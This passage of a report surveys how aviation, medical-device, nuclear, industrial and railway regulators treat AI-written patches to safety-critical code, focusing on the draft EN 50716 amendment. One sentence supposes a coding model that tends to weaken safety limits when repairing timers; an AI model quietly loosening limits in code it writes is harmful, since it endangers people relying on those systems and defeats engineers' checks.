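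EASA published Issue 3 of its Concept Paper on AI on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. Concept papers set out the agency's thinking before it makes rules and are not binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, notes that Issue 3 allows off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on how critical their function is. Those limits apply to models that form part of an aviation system, so they do not cover ordinary code that a model wrote.

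Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 3 nor the summary in its September conference paper mentions tools for writing software. The agency's clearest statement on such tools is still in the body of that paper, where it accepts that full verification may make qualification unnecessary. The paper also encourages early, non-binding discussions between authorities and applicants about new uses of AI. A company that wants to use an agent on avionics code could reasonably ask for one.

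The industry standard that both agencies are waiting for also concerns AI in products, and its title refers to the "Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee writing the standard, gave a target date of the end of 2025. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from June, gave the end of 2026. The committee's remit includes AI "for use with" aeronautical systems, so it could cover development tools in a later document.

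AI may also help prepare the compliance documents that approvers review. AVweb reports that one of ten finalists in an aviation AI competition at EASA's September conference was a system that helps engineers work through certification requirements. If such a system drafts the compliance report for a patch that another AI wrote, the signatory will also have to check the report against the evidence.

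### The FDA and the MHRA

The FDA's newest document on generative AI is a discussion paper from 18 August 2026. It covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality" (quoted by the law firm Katten, 2026). An infusion pump that runs ordinary C code falls outside that definition, even if a model wrote every line. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and suggests grading each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

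One difficulty that the FDA raises there does not apply to the pump. The agency's quality rule requires verification when a design changes after release, but a device with generative AI inside may drift without any discrete change, as FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* explains. An AI-written patch to conventional code is a discrete change, and the code then stays the same until the manufacturer installs the next patch, so the ordinary procedure for design changes suits such patches well.

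The FDA does not appear to have published a position on AI-written code in conventional devices. Its non-binding guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, covers software that manufacturers use in production or in their quality system, so it would matter to a company that used AI to sort its change requests or check its approval records. Consultants have published their own advice on AI-written device code. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) addresses software for which an engineer describes the aim and accepts the model's code with little or no editing. It calls the human the director and the model the author, which describes how the work is done, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assign responsibility on that basis.

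The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* notes that manufacturers' quality systems must ensure traceability and accountability for decisions and actions, from a device's conception through development to approval. This applies to devices generally, so someone must also be accountable for a patch to an ordinary pump. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, published on 10 September 2026, makes recommendations for a future framework and reports that the public wants accountability to remain clear, but it covers the use of AI in healthcare, not the programming of conventional devices. In October, FDA and MHRA officials discussed frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined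 frameworks for regulating genAI*, but they were also talking about AI products.

### Nuclear and industrial regulators

The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper in September 2024 on developing AI systems for nuclear use. Neither the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) appears to have taken a public position on conventional code that an AI wrote.

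The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both have general rules that would apply to AI-written patches. The NRC requires design changes to go through controls as strict as those for the original design. The organisation that did the original design must approve them, unless the plant's operator designates another responsible organisation. The original designer of a thirty-year-old reactor protection system may no longer exist, in which case the operator would have to find another organisation competent to judge the patch. For computer-based safety systems, the ONR looks for evidence of high-quality development and, separately, for independent checks on the finished system. Evidence that a company's AI agent works well would not replace those checks.

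The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires chemical plants to have a written procedure for managing changes to the process and its equipment. The procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, and who authorises it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety. Neither agency appears to have published anything specific on AI-written control code. An inspector reviewing the timer patch would probably ask for the same records as for any other change, but neither agency has confirmed this.

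### The draft amendment to the railway standard

Railways have gone further than the other industries. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published EN 50716 in 2023 as the European standard for railway software, including software for trains and signalling. It grades software from basic integrity, for functions with little bearing on safety, up to SIL 4. In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment, prA1, that deals directly with generative AI in software development. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the draft.

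The committee wrote the amendment because people had misread the standard. Table A.3 of EN 50716 grades techniques for designing a program's architecture, and it includes a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The table makes no recommendation about AI at basic integrity and advises against it at SIL 1 to 4. A cautious assessor could take that row to mean that developers must not use a language model for any work on a SIL-rated program. The amendment explains that the table covers functions that run in the finished system.

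| Part of EN 50716 | What the draft adds | Effect on an AI-written patch |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7, tool classes | Tools of classes T1, T2 and T3 can all contain AI | A coding agent goes into a class according to what its output can affect, like any other tool |
| 6.7, changing tools | Developers should consider how to reproduce results over the long term, and should record the versions of models, data sets and external services | The patch's records should identify the model |
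| 7.3, architecture | Table A.3 does not apply directly to support tools, application data or the production of source code | The advice against AI in SIL-rated functions does not directly rule out AI-written code |
| Annex C.3 | An explanation of generative AI, with guidance on its uses and difficulties | Background for the developer and the assessor |

The third row of this table matters most. A signalling company that asked an agent to repair a timer in a SIL 4 program could cite the amendment to show its assessor that Table A.3 is not an obstacle. The amendment does not supply evidence in favour of the patch, and the company would still have to meet every other requirement for SIL 4 software and for T3 tools.

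The draft's examples of uses for generative AI include writing code from plain-language specifications, creating test cases from requirements, producing documentation from code, and comparing test results with the expected ones. According to iTeh Standards, the guidance on tools also covers output checks, independence between roles, staff competence and document integrity. Independence matters because EN 50716 separates the roles of implementer, tester, verifier and validator. If one agent did the work of all four, readers couldn't tell from the names on the documents that a single model had produced everything.

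The draft's advice on reproducibility mainly concerns cloud-based tools, whose models can change without any action by the user. It suggests keeping local copies, especially in case the supplier discontinues a tool or greatly changes its interface. If a tool's model keeps changing, the company may need to coordinate with the supplier or build its own way of tracking versions.

A company can't keep a copy of a model that it reaches only through a provider's servers. If the provider withdraws the model, the company can still rebuild the train's software from the archived patch, but it can no longer investigate the model, for instance by checking whether it tends to weaken limits when asked to repair timers.

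The draft's foreword states that the amendment adds no new technical requirements. This is accurate but slightly understates the amendment's effect. The text on changing tools only says what developers "should" consider, but it would go into the main body of the standard, where an assessor will see it and could reasonably ask for a record that the developer considered it. Annex C.3, by contrast, is informative, so it cannot set a minimum amount of checking for AI-written code at any SIL.

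The committee explained that standards for AI in safety-critical work were still at an early stage, which made it hard to loosen the current restrictions on AI in railway functions. It also wanted to leave developers free to explore AI where this is safe. Both reasons are sensible, but they leave assessors without guidance on how thoroughly people must check an agent's patch at SIL 4.

The amendment is not yet in force. CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and no result appears to be public. The catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 25 April 2027, but CENELEC sent out the draft about four months after its target date, so publication could slip too. If the amended text becomes available on the planned date, national standards bodies will have until April 2028 to adopt it and until April 2030 to withdraw conflicting standards. CENELEC warns that the draft may change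 without notice, so a company can use it to prepare but can't yet cite it as part of the standard.

### Existing rules, new guidance or a ban at the highest grades

Some people in industry and government think the existing rules are enough. The FAA's statement that companies are responsible however they create their evidence fits this view, as does the railway committee's decision to add no requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups made a similar case for devices with AI inside, pointing to controls already in the quality rule, such as complaint handling and the control of faulty products. The argument is stronger for an AI-written patch than for those devices, because engineers already know how to check ordinary code. Several of the regulators' AI documents are also running late, so special rules could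 be out of date before they took effect.

Leaving the rules alone is a problem because people read them differently. A committee of specialists thought the misunderstanding over Table A.3 serious enough to amend the standard. It is also uncertain how AI tools can be qualified. In his slides *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, sees value in having AI write requirements from existing code. But he asks whether anyone can qualify such a tool for certification credit without human involvement, because its results are probabilistic. Two assessors could in good faith give the plant opposite answers about the same patch. Guidance on AI tools, such as the appendix planned for TS 22440, could reduce this risk without adding requirements.

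The most cautious position is to keep AI away from software at the highest safety grades, at least until there is more experience. A fault at Level A or SIL 4 can kill many people, and there is no public service record of AI-written patches in such systems. The FAA recommends a similar approach for AI on board aircraft, which is to start with less critical functions and move up as experience grows. A company could do the same with its coding agents without waiting for a regulator.

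A ban that applied to everyone would be as hard to enforce as any other rule based on authorship. It would also apply at Level A, where checking is already strictest, and deny the most critical systems a possible source of repairs. It would change nothing at Level C, where DO-178C doesn't require a second person to read the code.

More guidance like the railway guidance seems the most useful next step. It should say that the engineer who requests a patch counts as its developer, and how much human checking an agent's patch needs at each grade. For the lower grades, that could mean having a second person read AI-written patches. Companies that start with those grades would also gain the operating experience that supporters of a ban want to see.
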